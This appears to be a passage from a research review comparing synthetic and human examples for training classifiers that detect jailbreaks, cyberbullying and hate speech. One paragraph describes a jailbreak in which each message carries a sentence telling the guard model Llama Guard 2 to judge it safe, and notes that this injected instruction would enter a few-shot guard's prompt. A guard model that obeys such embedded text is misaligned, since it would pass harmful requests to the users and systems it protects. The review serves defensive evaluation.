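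The fine-tuned guard was trained on thousands of attacks and thousands of ordinary requests, while the few-shot guard was given five attacks at a time and no harmless examples. Peng and colleagues also set the fine-tuned guard's threshold so that it refused no more requests on its training data than before. The gap between the two guards therefore doesn't show that training makes better use of the same data. A fair test would give the few-shot guard harmless examples and compare the two at the same false positive rate.

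The variants themselves helped the fine-tuned guard. When it was trained on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per method, the rate fell to about 1.3%. A more capable generator reduced the fine-tuned guard's failures by about another 40% but made little difference to the other defences, including the few-shot guard.

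Some variants were not attacks. One was meant to be a request for a bomb made from household items but was instead a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. It would be a mislabelled example in the few-shot guard's pool.

Real attacks used as examples can also contain instructions aimed at the guard. To get one jailbreak past Llama Guard 2, Peng and colleagues added a sentence to each message telling the guard to judge it safe. If a guard retrieves this jailbreak as an example, that instruction enters its prompt too.

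Peng and colleagues used software to produce the attacks, so the experiment had no pool of human-written ones. It shows that adding variants to a few observed attacks can help a lot, but not how those variants would compare with an equal number of human-written attacks.

### Separating synthetic labels from synthetic texts

Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, studied how to detect cyberbullying between children. Their human data were 2,192 WhatsApp messages from role-play exercises in which pupils acted as bullies, victims and supporters. Experts labelled about 30% of the messages harmful. Language models wrote their own conversations from the same starting situations.

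Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on different combinations of texts and labels. They repeated the training at least 45 times for each combination and tested the resulting models on 439 of the human messages. The last row below gives calculated scores for a classifier that labels every message harmless.

| Training texts | Labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
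| Human | Experts | 81.5% | 77.0% |
| Human | Llama 3.3 | 79.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama, same number | Llama | 73.4% | 63.3% |
| Llama, twice as many | Llama | 75.8% | 67.0% |
| None | None | 69.7% | 41.1% |

Changing only the labels lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about ten of the test messages. Changing the texts as well, with sets of equal size, lowered it by another 5.7 points. The texts therefore seem to account for more of the shortfall than the labels do. This assumes that Llama labels its own texts about as accurately as it labels children's messages, which nobody checked. No condition paired synthetic texts with expert labels.

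Doubling the number of synthetic messages recovered 2.4 of the lost points, but the larger set still performed worse than half as many human messages. Relative to the always-harmless classifier, it achieved 52% of the human messages' gain in accuracy and 72% of their gain in macro-F1. Correct labels on harmless messages count heavily towards accuracy, and they are easy to get when 70% of the test messages are harmless.

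GPT-4o was the best classifier but not the best source of training data. When asked directly, it labelled 83.1% of the test messages correctly, more than Llama (80.4%) and more than BERT trained on expert labels. But BERT did worse when trained on GPT-4o's labels than on Llama's. When trained on an equal-sized set of texts generated by GPT-4o, BERT reached only 70.2% accuracy and 45.1% macro-F1, barely better than calling everything harmless. With texts from Grok 2, its accuracy was 52.2%. A team choosing a generator should therefore test the examples it produces rather than rely on its score as a classifier.

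The synthetic results were probably weak because the synthetic messages were repetitive. Kazemi and colleagues found that accuracy often exceeded 90% on synthetic validation messages but was usually below 83% on human ones. They suggest that the synthetic messages were less varied and so easier to predict.

The human messages were not entirely natural either, since the children were acting out assigned roles. Real bullying might differ from both sets. The labelling rules listed messages that defend a victim as a category of cyberbullying, which a model would be unlikely to guess. Adding the experts' guidelines to the prompt raised Grok's accuracy on the development set from 75.9% to 81.3%.

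### Repetition and variety in synthetic abuse

*Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) reports the same problem in a related task, rewriting toxic texts to remove the toxicity. Every model trained on synthetic toxic texts did worse than the one trained on human data. The human data contained 390 different insults. Qwen3 32B used one swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data.

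In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by generating a large and varied set of texts. They had GPT-4o describe the people likely to have written hateful posts on the message board 4chan, then added general-purpose personas from another collection. Eight language models wrote short speeches in the voices of 2,285 of these personas, expressing positive or negative views of 34 groups of people. This produced 791,283 usable texts. Generating them took about $120 in fees and 40 hours of processor time, not counting the cost of labelling.

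Zhang, Yang and colleagues labelled a text hateful if at least four of six automatic judges classified it that way. Only 13.9% of the texts met this threshold. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a balanced set of 67,452 texts, and its average F1 on four outside benchmarks, three of them written by people, rose from 70.7% to 78.4%.

The researchers did not train the same model on an equal amount of human data, so the two kinds of data can't be compared directly. A rough comparison is possible with Cardiff-RoBERTa, a smaller detector trained on 13 human datasets. It averages 78.5% across the four benchmarks, almost the same as their model's average. But it scored 90.8% on one benchmark and no more than 83% on the others, perhaps because its training data included texts from the same source as that benchmark.

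The automatic labels were reliable mainly in clear cases. Three people each judged 400 of the texts. They all agreed on 281, and the automatic label matched theirs on 276 of those, or 98%. Across all 400 texts, the automatic label matched the majority judgment 87% of the time, so it matched on only about 72 of the 119 disputed texts, or 61%. People found the disputed texts difficult too, and the average kappa between pairs of annotators was just 0.41.

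### Gaps found so far

The table gives the human score minus the synthetic score in percentage points, so a positive number means human examples did better. Unless otherwise noted, each row compares equal numbers of human and synthetic examples.

| Study and task | Synthetic pool | Use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecher and colleagues: sentiment, topic and intent | Texts based on ten human examples per generation prompt | Prompt | About +4 in low- and medium-resource languages, +2 in high-resource ones |
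| The same tasks | The same texts, up to 400 | Training | Up to +10 and +5 |
| Kim and colleagues: film-review sentiment | Eight texts written for each input | Prompt | Negative against up to five real examples |
| Chen, Wu and colleagues: difficult reasoning tasks | Three questions written and answered by the model | Prompt | +1.6, or 0 if only the synthetic examples include reasoning |
| Li, Wang and Li: exam questions, GPT-4 | Examples written for each question | Prompt | +0.5 |
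| Amin and colleagues: news topics | Private texts generated from real ones | Prompt | +6.0 with 64 of each, −3.4 with 64 synthetic and four real |
| Wu, Lu and Mou: content moderation | Cases written for each post | Prompt, with possible extra training on the human side | +2.6, numbers of examples possibly unequal |
| Kazemi and colleagues: cyberbullying | Human texts with model labels | Training | +2.4 |
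| The same task | Model texts with model labels | Training | +8.1, or +5.7 with twice as many synthetic texts |
| Peng and colleagues: jailbreaks | Variants of observed attacks | Both | No human pool |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues: hate speech | Speeches by invented characters | Training | No matched human pool |
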